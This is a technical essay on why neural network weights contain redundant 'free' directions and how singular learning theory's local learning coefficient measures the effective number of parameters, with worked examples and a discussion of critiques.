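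But a Jacobian describes only small changes, so a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian does not guarantee a free direction. Suppose the output is $p_1 + p_2^2$, and $p_2 = 0$ throughout the training data. The output's derivative with respect to $p_2$ is $2p_2 = 0$, so the Hessian is zero for the weights that feed $p_2$. If one of those weights changes by $\delta$ and its input is 1, the output changes by $\delta^2$ and the behavioural loss rises by $\delta^4$. The weight is therefore not free, although the loss is very flat around it. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues count $d$ zero eigenvalues for a Jacobian dependence but not necessarily $d$ free directions.

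A direction that never affects the next layer can't affect the output, so researchers can find some free parameters by looking at only adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that an unused direction further downstream necessarily creates zero eigenvalues in the earlier layers. Their argument works for one input at a time if the layers are equally wide. It can fail over a whole dataset, because the earlier direction that leads to the unused one may differ between inputs.

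### Units that switch together

Dependent activations and dependent Jacobians each create free parameters within a single weight matrix. The remaining source that Bushnaq and colleagues identify involves two matrices, because a change to a unit's incoming weights needs a matching change to its outgoing weights.

ReLU multiplies a preactivation by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. Suppose that on the training data $s$ units always have the same multiplier $r(x)$. Bushnaq and colleagues call such units *synchronized*. If $W$ holds their incoming weights, $V$ their outgoing weights and $z(x)$ the previous layer's values, the block contributes

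$$V\,r(x)\,W z(x) = r(x)\,VW z(x).$$

When $s$ ReLU units switch on and off together on the training data, their incoming weights $W$ and outgoing weights $V$ affect the output on that data only through the product $VW$, as with the value and output matrices of an attention head. Replacing $W$ with $CW$ and $V$ with $VC^{-1}$, for an invertible $s \times s$ matrix $C$, therefore preserves the output on that data if the new units switch on and off on the same inputs as before. A matrix $C$ with no negative entries is sufficient, because each new preactivation is then a nonnegative combination of the old ones and has the same sign.

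Suppose two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, both with outgoing weight 1, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ always have the same sign on the training data. Replacing $z$ with $Cz$, where $C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying the outgoing weights by $C^{-1}$ gives a network whose first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$ with outgoing weight 1 and whose second unit still computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ but has outgoing weight 0. On the training data, both networks output $z_1 + z_2$ when the units are on and 0 when they are off. The original network seems to add the results of two units, while the new one uses only one. On a new input with $z = (2,-1)$, the original network outputs 2 and the new one outputs 1.

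A block of $s$ units has $s^2$ free directions, one for each entry of $C$, if its incoming weights are linearly independent on the data. The $s$ diagonal entries are the ordinary rescalings, which every ReLU unit has, and the other $s(s-1)$ come from the synchronization. A layer of eight units has 8 free directions if no two units are synchronized, 16 if they form four pairs, 32 if they form two blocks of four, and 64 if all eight switch together. In that last case the layer acts on the data as a linear map with an on/off switch, and a single matrix could replace the two weight matrices.

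These counts can overlap with those from dependent activations. If a block's preactivations span only $t$ dimensions on the training data, Bushnaq and colleagues count $t^2$ additional free directions for the block instead of $s^2$, because the dependences in the previous layer already account for the rest.

Attention heads can synchronize too. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on every training input, we can add combinations of one head's value vectors to the other's and adjust the output matrices to cancel the change. This gives the pair $2d_{head}^2$ free directions beyond the usual $d_{head}^2$ per head, if the two value matrices together have full rank. Two heads the size of GPT-2 Small's, with 64 dimensions each, would have 8,192 extra directions, doubling the number of free directions in their value and output matrices. The heads can have the same patterns on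 the training data even if their $W_Q^\top W_K$ matrices differ, so their patterns may not match on other text.

### Dependences that are only approximate

Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact dependences or exactly synchronized units to be common in real models, so they ask how far the weights can move while the behavioural loss rises by at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the activations along some direction, measured as the square root of the Gram matrix's eigenvalue. If a weight on that direction changes by $\delta$, the next preactivation changes by about $\delta\sigma$. Assuming that the output responds about one for one, the loss rises by about $\delta^2\sigma^2$, so the change stays within the tolerance as long as

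$$\delta \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sigma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a weight on a direction of size 1 can move by only 0.1. On a direction of size 0.02, it can move by 5, which can turn $(1,0,0)$ into something like $(6,5,-5)$. Bushnaq and colleagues treat a direction as unused when its size $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For each unused direction, they subtract one parameter per unit in the next layer from the effective parameter count, which measures how many parameters matter at the chosen tolerance.

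The assumption about the output matters because a direction with small activations can still be important. If later layers amplify the direction of size 0.02 tenfold, the weight on it can move by only 0.5.

For ReLU units, the corresponding condition is that two units differ on only a few inputs, or by small amounts. Mixing their weights then raises the loss in proportion to their mean squared difference.

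A tolerance gives a clear-cut count of free parameters only if there is a gap between the small eigenvalues and the large ones. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) reports no such gap in trained classifiers. The eigenvalues of their Fisher information matrix, which equals the loss Hessian when the classifier fits its data perfectly, are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in the tolerance would then free roughly the same number of additional directions, so a count of free parameters needs to include the tolerance.

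### What weight decay settles

Most developers train with weight decay, which removes only some of the freedom to choose between equivalent parametrizations. If only one of many equivalent settings has the smallest weights, weight decay favors that one, and the others would hardly matter in practice.

Weight decay removes unused directions. Among the rows that give the same output as $(1,0,0)$ on the training data, the one with the smallest sum of squares is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Its sum is 2/3, compared with 1 for the original and 86 for $(6,5,-5)$. This row gives zero on the unused direction $(1,1,-1)$, so a new activation's component along that direction has no effect on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this is one way in which weight decay improves performance on unfamiliar inputs. But the row is harder to interpret than the original, because it has an inhibitory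 weight from the second unit even though reading only $h_1$ gives the same output on the training data.

Weight decay also balances factors. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, study a loss that depends on two matrices only through their product, plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of all the squared entries. For a head's value and output matrices, they prove that wherever the gradient is zero,

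$$W_O^\top W_O = W_V W_V^\top.$$

In the limit of infinitely small training steps, the difference between the two sides shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the training time.

Take the head from the previous section with $W_O W_V = \mathrm{diag}(3,1)$. The squared entries of its two matrices add up to 12 in the plain version and to 22 in the version with a −3. The minimum is 8, which the head reaches when both matrices are $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt3, 1)$. However, rotating the head's internal coordinates by 45 degrees gives

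$$W_V \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.22 & -0.71 \\ 1.22 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.22 & 1.22 \\ -0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix},$$

with the same product and the same total of 8. Kobayashi and colleagues' result leaves exactly this freedom, since any rotation or reflection between balanced factors satisfies the condition. The individual entries of the two matrices, including their signs, are still arbitrary. For a head with 64 dimensions, weight decay removes 2,080 of the 4,096 free directions and leaves 2,016.

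In an attention head with rotary position encodings, weight decay fixes the rescaling of each coordinate pair of the queries and keys but leaves the rotation free.

| Source of freedom | Free directions | Left after weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of one ReLU unit | 1 | 0 |
| Unused activation direction, next layer of $d'$ units | $d'$ | 0 |
| Value–output basis of one head | $d_{head}^2$ | $d_{head}(d_{head}-1)/2$ |
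| Block of $s$ synchronized ReLU units | $s^2$ | $s(s-1)/2$ |

The last two rows assume that the products of the factors have full rank. For synchronized units, the remaining rotations must also preserve the on/off pattern on the data.

Weight decay does not even determine how many units compute a function. In the example with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, the squared weights add up to 4. The sum falls to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ if a single unit computes a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$ and its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Two identical units with balanced weights, each contributing half of the output, also give $2\sqrt2$. (The ½ and ½ solution in the first section had an advantage over a single unit only because the incoming weights were fixed.) By favouring $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2)$, weight decay also affects behaviour outside the training data,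 where the outputs of the original units and the merged one differ.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove their results for idealized training, but they find the same tendency in practice. When they trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the factors became balanced, and stronger decay balanced them faster. In the pretrained language model LLaMA 2 7B, corresponding rows of the query and key matrices mostly have equal lengths in the first head of each layer. Across all heads, the total squared size of the factors is close to the minimum possible for their product. Badly unbalanced factors therefore seem to be rare in that model, which supports the part of the objection about scale.

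Weight decay also changes which function the network learns. Kobayashi and colleagues show that penalizing the squared entries of two factors has the same local minima as penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product, which pushes small singular values to zero. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention weights sharply reduced the rank of both $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) changed little. With the MLP decay at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

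### Measurements in trained networks

Early experiments established that near-zero curvature is common. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that trained networks had a few large eigenvalues, which depended on the data, and many near zero, whose number grew with network size. These results don't show how many of the directions with near-zero curvature are truly free.

A more direct measure is the *batch functional dimension*, which *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines as the number of independent directions in weight space that change the outputs on a batch of inputs. The remaining directions are free on that batch, at least to first order. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that for a given batch, the on/off pattern of the units determines this dimension, apart from a negligible set of weights. Reordering or rescaling the units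 doesn't change the dimension.

A small example is $f(x) = b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + c) + d$ on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If the unit is off on all three inputs, only $d$ matters, and the other 3 parameters are free. If it is on for exactly two, the only freedom is the ordinary rescaling. If it is on for all three, the function is a straight line on the data, and there is a second free direction besides rescaling, because raising $c$ by $t$ has the same effect as raising $d$ by $bt$.

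They then trained networks with three hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using 6,000 training images. The network with 30 units per hidden layer has 25,720 parameters, of which the rescalings make 90 free on any data. On random inputs, the dimension fell during training from its maximum of 25,630 to 24,769, leaving 951 directions free. In most of their other runs, the dimension on random inputs was at or near its maximum.

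The dimension was lower on the training images and fell throughout training. It also fell on the test images, though more slowly. The gap between the maximum and the dimension on the training images was larger in wider networks, partly because the dataset is limited in size. Ten output probabilities that add up to 1 have nine independent values, so 6,000 images can constrain at most 54,000 directions, and the widest network has 82,205 parameters. The network with 30 units per layer has well under 54,000 parameters, so a shortage of images does not explain its extra freedom.

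These experiments measured only the total freedom, not how much of it came from dependent activations, dependent Jacobians or synchronized units. One result suggests that some came from dependent activations in the input layer. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the pixels, the dimension on the training images rose almost to the maximum. MNIST images have border pixels that are always black, and each of these frees one weight for every unit in the first hidden layer. Noise removes such dependences, but it also changes the units' on/off patterns, so the result does not isolate the cause. The networks were also small and fully connected, and synchronization may be much more or less common among the heads of a large transformer.

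The dimension also depends on how difficult the task is. Replacing some training labels with random ones raised the dimension on the training images, most clearly in networks with 50 or 60 units per layer. *Optimization and variability can coexist* reports a similar result for the Fisher matrix. The network could still fit shuffled labels, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common during training and the very smallest became rarer.

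The number of free directions is not parametrization-invariant, since Zhao and colleagues note that it can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and six weights can output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ using only its first hidden unit, with the second unit's outgoing weight set to 0. If the second unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, three independent directions change the outputs to first order on a varied set of inputs, which leaves three free. If the second unit duplicates the first, only two directions change the outputs, which leaves four free.

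## Singular learning theory and the number of parameters that matter

A count of free directions depends on the weight setting and treats every direction as either free or not. A weight fits neither category well if changing it by $\delta$ raises the loss by only $\delta^4$. *Singular learning theory* (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about twenty years, offers a finer measure based on how quickly the set of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered.

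### The volume of good weights

Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the *population loss*, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weight vectors near $w^*$ whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. Suppose that near the minimum the loss equals $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The weight vectors with loss below $\varepsilon$ then form a ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. If there are ten weights but only eight appear in the loss, the other two can vary within the neighbourhood without changing it, and the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{4}$. In both cases the exponent is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

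Watanabe proved that an exponent exists much more generally, mainly on the condition that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its power series around each point. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and $m$, the *multiplicity*, is a positive whole number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent at a particular minimum the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). Watanabe's original *learning coefficient* covers the whole weight space and equals the smallest LLC among the global minima. If $m=1$, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights that accurately.

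In a *regular* model, different weights give different functions, and every small change in the weights changes the function to first order. The LLC is then $d/2$ everywhere, so it gives no information beyond the parameter count. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning they violate these conditions. For the duplicate units with fixed incoming weights, the loss $5(a_1+a_2-1)^2$ is below $\varepsilon$ on a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Both the plain network and the inflated one therefore have an LLC of 1/2, which corresponds to one parameter that matters.

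### Minima that are not quadratic

In the examples so far, the LLC has been half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, but this fails for the loss $w^4$. This loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. In terms of volume, $w$ counts as half a parameter, even though the Hessian is zero at the minimum.

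Free directions can also interfere with each other. Let a tiny linear network compute $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, let the right answer always be zero, and let the average of $x^2$ be 1. The loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes. At the origin, either weight can move alone for free, but moving both raises the loss. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition is $|w_1w_2| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, and the area is

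$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left[\sqrt\varepsilon + \int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{w}\,dw\right] = 4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The Hessian at the origin is zero, and changing either weight alone from there leaves the loss unchanged, but the two weights together count as one parameter. The logarithm comes from the extra volume around the point where the two lines of solutions cross.

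In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, said that singular learning theory is worth having because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy. If networks had only generic symmetries such as ReLU rescaling, he would consider their singular nature a "boring technical thing".

For a loss that is a product of even powers, $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$, the coefficient at the origin is the smallest of the numbers $1/(2k_j)$, and $m$ counts how many weights attain it. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ therefore has $\lambda = 1/4$. A deep theorem of algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, makes it possible to rewrite any analytic loss in this form with new variables $u$. The new variables also stretch volumes by a factor that behaves like $|u_1|^{h_1}\cdots|u_d|^{h_d}$, and the formula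 becomes

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

minimized over all the coordinate patches that the rewriting needs. To check this on $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, put $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$. The loss becomes $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and areas stretch by $|u_1|$, so $k_1 = h_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, which is $d/2$ as it should be. For realistic networks, nobody knows how to carry out this rewriting in practice.

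### Why Bayesian learning favours a small coefficient

Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over settings of the weights rather than selecting one. It starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ and, after $n$ data points, assigns each setting a *posterior* density proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those data (the negative log-likelihood). The posterior probability of a neighbourhood of $w^*$ is proportional to the integral of this expression over the neighbourhood.

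Only weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum contribute much, because the exponential suppresses the rest. Their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the integral is the *free energy*:

$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

A low free energy means a high posterior probability. In a regular model, the penalty is $\tfrac d2\log n$, the same as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. Watanabe's result replaces the parameter count $d$ with $2\lambda$.

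If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller coefficient has the higher posterior probability, and its advantage grows with the number of data points $n$. Ignoring constants, a solution with $\lambda = 4$ is $n$ times as probable as one with $\lambda = 5$. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference *internal model selection*. If the losses differ, which solution is more probable depends on $n$. Suppose solution A has $\lambda = 5$, solution B has $\lambda = 20$, and B's loss is lower by 0.01. B has the lower free energy once $0.01\,n > 15\log n$, at about 14,400 data points. Below that, most of the posterior probability is on A, although A fits the data less well. SLT researchers call this kind of switch from one solution to another a *phase transition*.

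The coefficient also determines how well Bayesian predictions generalize. If we average the predictions of all weight settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities, the expected error on new data exceeds its minimum by about $\lambda/n$.

### Flatness and changes of coordinates

Researchers had long suspected that networks at "flat" minima, where the loss rises slowly around the trained weights, generalize better than networks at "sharp" ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness depend on the parametrization. For example, a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, trained to output 1 on the single input $x=1$, has loss $(aw-1)^2$. At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $2(a^2+w^2)$, which is 4 at $w=a=1$ but about 200 at $w=10$, $a=0.1$, although both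 settings give the same function. They proved that any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is nonzero can be reparametrized, without changing the function, to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

Using the total volume of the low-loss region instead doesn't help. In the example, weights with $aw$ close to 1 form an endless strip with infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero weight matrices has a low-loss region of infinite volume, so all of them are equally flat by this measure.

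Weight decay favours balanced weights, so flatness isn't completely arbitrary in trained networks. In the example, weight decay selects $a = w$, which is also the flattest solution. Even when the scale of the weights is fixed, though, flatness does not reliably indicate how well a network generalizes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that in synthetic tasks both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly.

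The LLC doesn't change under rescaling. Lau and colleagues prove that it is invariant under any smooth change of the weights that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Near a given point, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume $\tilde V(\varepsilon)$ therefore satisfies

$$c_1V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2V(\varepsilon),$$

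and constant factors can't alter the exponent in the limit. The proof covers the symmetries of a network, including reorderings of units, changes of basis inside attention heads and rotations of the residual stream.

Two weight settings can compute the same function and have different LLCs. Let a network compute $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$, again with zero as the right answer, so that the loss is $w_1^2w_2^4$. The settings $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both output zero on every input. Near $(0,1)$ the loss behaves like $w_1^2$ and the LLC is 1/2, while near $(1,0)$ it behaves like $w_2^4$ and the LLC is 1/4. The LLC is the same for all settings connected by symmetries, but the function does not always determine it.

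### An effective number of parameters

Interpretability researchers want to know how many ways the weights can change while the network does nearly the same thing, and the standard LLC doesn't quite measure this. Some of the volume near a minimum may belong to other functions that happen to have the same loss. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the LLC isn't well defined away from one. Bushnaq and colleagues solve both problems by replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss, which always has a minimum at the trained weights. Because matching the trained network's outputs is stricter than matching its loss, the coefficient $\lambda_B$ of the behavioural loss is at least as large as that of the training loss.

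The limit $\varepsilon\to0$ is a problem too, because only exact degeneracies survive it. Trained networks contain noise that a researcher would rather ignore. For example, a transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) can have parts whose removal improves its loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't take the limit, and define the coefficient at a chosen tolerance:

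$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon).$$

This is the slope of the volume curve at $\varepsilon$ on a log-log plot. The *effective parameter count* is twice this coefficient for the behavioural loss, $N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\varepsilon)$.

Their example is a single weight with loss $L = c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. To find the volume, write $u = w^2$. The boundary of the region is where $u^2 + c^2u = \varepsilon$, and if $u$ is the positive root, $V(\varepsilon) = 2\sqrt u$. Differentiating gives

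$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2u}\cdot\frac{du}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2u(2u+c^2)} = \frac{u+c^2}{2(2u+c^2)}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $c^4$, the quadratic term dominates and $\lambda$ is close to 1/2. When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $c^4$, the quartic term dominates and $\lambda$ is close to 1/4. At $\varepsilon = 2c^4$ the root is $u = c^2$ and $\lambda$ is exactly 1/3. For $c = 0.1$:

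| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ | Twice $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |

Bushnaq and colleagues give two wrong exponents for this example. They put the crossover at $c^{1/4}$, but it should be near $c^4$, and they give the volume at small $\varepsilon$ as $2\varepsilon^{1/2}/c^2$, but it should be $2\varepsilon^{1/2}/c$. With $c=0.1$, their crossover would be at about 0.56, so a tolerance of 0.01 would seem to be well inside the quadratic range. That tolerance is actually a hundred times larger than $c^4$, and the quadratic term barely affects the volume. The two limiting values of $\lambda$ are correct, and so is the example's conclusion that the number of parameters that matter depends on the tolerance.

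Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a fully parametrization-invariant representation that captures a network's behaviour up to $\varepsilon$ would need $N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon)$ parameters. If so, any method that tries to remove phantom structure could aim for this effective parameter count. They don't prove the conjecture, and it can't be literally true in small cases where the count is a fraction such as 0.67, since a representation has a whole number of parameters. It is more plausible as an approximation for large networks, where fractions from many weights add up.

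They leave the choice of $\varepsilon$ open and suggest that it should depend on the question. For several models trained on the same task from different random starts, they suggest a tolerance about the size of the variation between the models.

Using a finite tolerance also loses the guarantee of invariance, because Lau and colleagues' proof applies only in the limit of zero tolerance. The symmetries of a network are mostly linear changes that multiply every volume by the same constant, so they don't change the slope $\lambda(\varepsilon)$, provided that the neighbourhood moves with the weights. Nonlinear changes can alter it. For $L = w^2$, the slope is 1/2 at every tolerance. In a new coordinate $u$ with $w = u + u^3$, which is smooth and has a smooth inverse, the slope is still 1/2 in the limit. But at $\varepsilon = 100$, where $w = 10$ and $u = 2$, it is only 5/26, or about 0.19. The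 effective parameter count is therefore well defined only for a stated tolerance and a stated way of measuring volume in weight space.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent from the average loss of random nearby weights. Suppose that $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$ and that we draw weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly we favour low loss. The amount $e$ by which their loss exceeds the minimum then has a density proportional to

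$$e^{\lambda-1}\exp(-n\beta e),$$

in which the first factor is the rate at which volume grows with the loss. The average of this distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ therefore recovers $\lambda$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The estimate is small at a degenerate minimum because the loss barely rises as the sampled weights move away from it. With these settings, the sampled weights have an excess loss of around $\lambda(\log n)/n$, where $(\log n)/n$ is about 0.000014 for a million data points. The estimate therefore reflects the geometry at a particular scale, much like $\lambda(\varepsilon)$.

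They draw the samples with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added random noise. The sampler starts at $w^*$. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, adds noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$ to keep them nearby. Once the loss has stopped rising, they compute the estimate from the average loss over the remaining steps. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable conditions the pull towards $w^*$ leaves the coefficient unchanged.

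The method needs careful tuning. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large can inflate the estimate or make the sampler diverge. A strong pull towards $w^*$ can outweigh the loss gradient. If the sampler reaches weights with a lower loss than $w^*$, the estimate can be negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning to give numerically stable estimates.

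The best test uses *deep linear networks*, which multiply several weight matrices together without any activation function. They compute only linear maps but have complicated degeneracies, and a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact learning coefficients. In randomly generated examples, the true coefficient tends to fall as the network gets deeper, although the number of parameters rises. Lau and colleagues built between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. Their estimates tracked the theoretical values closely across the whole range, but they tuned the sampler separately for each size, and some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

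For networks with activation functions, there is usually no exact LLC to compare estimates with. When Lau and colleagues trained the image network ResNet18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC was lower and the test accuracy higher. Training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. These results suggest that the estimates track something real, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate. Murfet, a co-author, told Filan that deep linear networks are less degenerate in important ways than ordinary networks, and that researchers have "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value. The effective parameter count depends on that absolute value, so this is a serious limitation.

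### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Developers train networks with gradient descent, which ends at a single weight setting, while Watanabe's theorems concern the posterior distribution. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), Bayesian learning is currently the best understood way of fitting singular models. That explains why the theory starts there, but it doesn't show that gradient descent favors the same weights. Murfet thinks the relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is very hard to establish and doesn't expect a solution soon.

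He does offer some evidence that stages of training resemble Bayesian phase transitions. Deep linear networks that start with small weights first learn a low-rank approximation of the target and then increase the rank in steps, and the estimated coefficient jumps as they do, as the Bayesian picture suggests. He and his colleagues also found four or five distinct stages in the training of transformers with about three million parameters, most of them not visible in the loss curve. But he says the step from Bayesian phase transitions to stages of training has no rigorous justification.

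The objection matters more for predicting that a trained network will have a low LLC, because without a link to gradient descent there is no reason to expect one. It matters less for using the LLC as the effective parameter count of a given network, because that count measures the volume around the trained weights however training arrived there.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, raises a different problem. Redundant parameters reduce the number of functions that a network can express, but the effect is too small to explain why networks generalize. A network can often fit randomly labelled images of digits, so its redundancy doesn't prevent it from learning functions that generalize badly. Lau and colleagues reply that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within a particular model, and not how simple the function is in itself. They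 give the example

$$f(x,w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x), \qquad 0\le w\le1,$$

where $f_1$ is a very simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=1$, which gives $f_1$, the loss is quadratic and $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $w=0$, which gives the lookup table, the loss behaves like $w^{16}$ and $\lambda = 1/16$. The model thus favours the more complicated function. They consider the example contrived and suspect that in real networks the weights work more like source code than like a tuning knob, but this is only a conjecture. Their reply concedes Skalse's logical point, since it would be circular to explain a bias towards simple functions by a bias towards low LLC. A low effective parameter count therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's algorithm is simple or easy to understand.

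### Does the infinite-data limit describe real networks?

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob accepts the theorems and the measurements but argues that the limit in the theorems is irrelevant to real networks. He considers a network with one hidden layer of 128 tanh units and 256 weights, whose single input is drawn from a normal distribution and whose correct output is always zero.

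Any function of this input is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of orthogonal functions, and the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. In a tanh network, the coefficients of the higher polynomials are extremely small. With $n$ data points, a squared coefficient far below $1/n$ has no noticeable effect, so the network behaves as if it had only the first few polynomials. The measured learning coefficient is at most about half the number of polynomials that matter, which grows only like $(\log n)^2$. In a sampling experiment by Vaintrob, the estimates grew at about this rate. He extrapolated that the measured value would reach its theoretical limit only with an astronomically large dataset.

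Vaintrob originally gave the limit as 64. A commenter pointed out that the true value is much lower, as did Watanabe by email. Vaintrob conceded the error in the discussion but said that the fundamental problem remained. The correction weakens his numerical argument, because if the estimate grows like $(\log n)^2$, it reaches a limit four times lower with only the square root of the number of data points. But the estimate still varies over a huge range of dataset sizes where SLT's limiting formula has a constant.

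The example $c^2w^2+w^4$ has the same problem on a small scale. Its LLC is 1/2 for every nonzero $c$, but with $c = 0.01$ the quadratic term starts to matter only at tolerances near $10^{-8}$. Since $n$ data points correspond to a tolerance of about $1/n$, Bayesian learning with a million data points would behave as if the LLC were close to 1/4.

The example also illustrates a second argument, which Vaintrob makes in a separate note, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. An exact singularity like that of $w^4$ is fragile, because almost any small disturbance adds a quadratic term, which returns the limit to the regular value apart from small corrections for the architecture's symmetries. An approximately singular loss may therefore describe a network well at realistic dataset sizes but give the wrong answer in the limit. Vaintrob considers, for example, approximating a weight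 matrix by a product of two smaller ones, where SLT makes a distinctive prediction if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero. In trained networks, most singular values instead decline gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob reports, without giving the full derivation, that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

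His other case is modular addition, where researchers have calculated the Bayesian behaviour with methods from statistical physics and confirmed the calculation in experiments. To first order, the network's neurons act like random draws from a fixed distribution, and each contributes the same amount to the free energy. That amount is irrational, whereas a learning coefficient would have to be rational.

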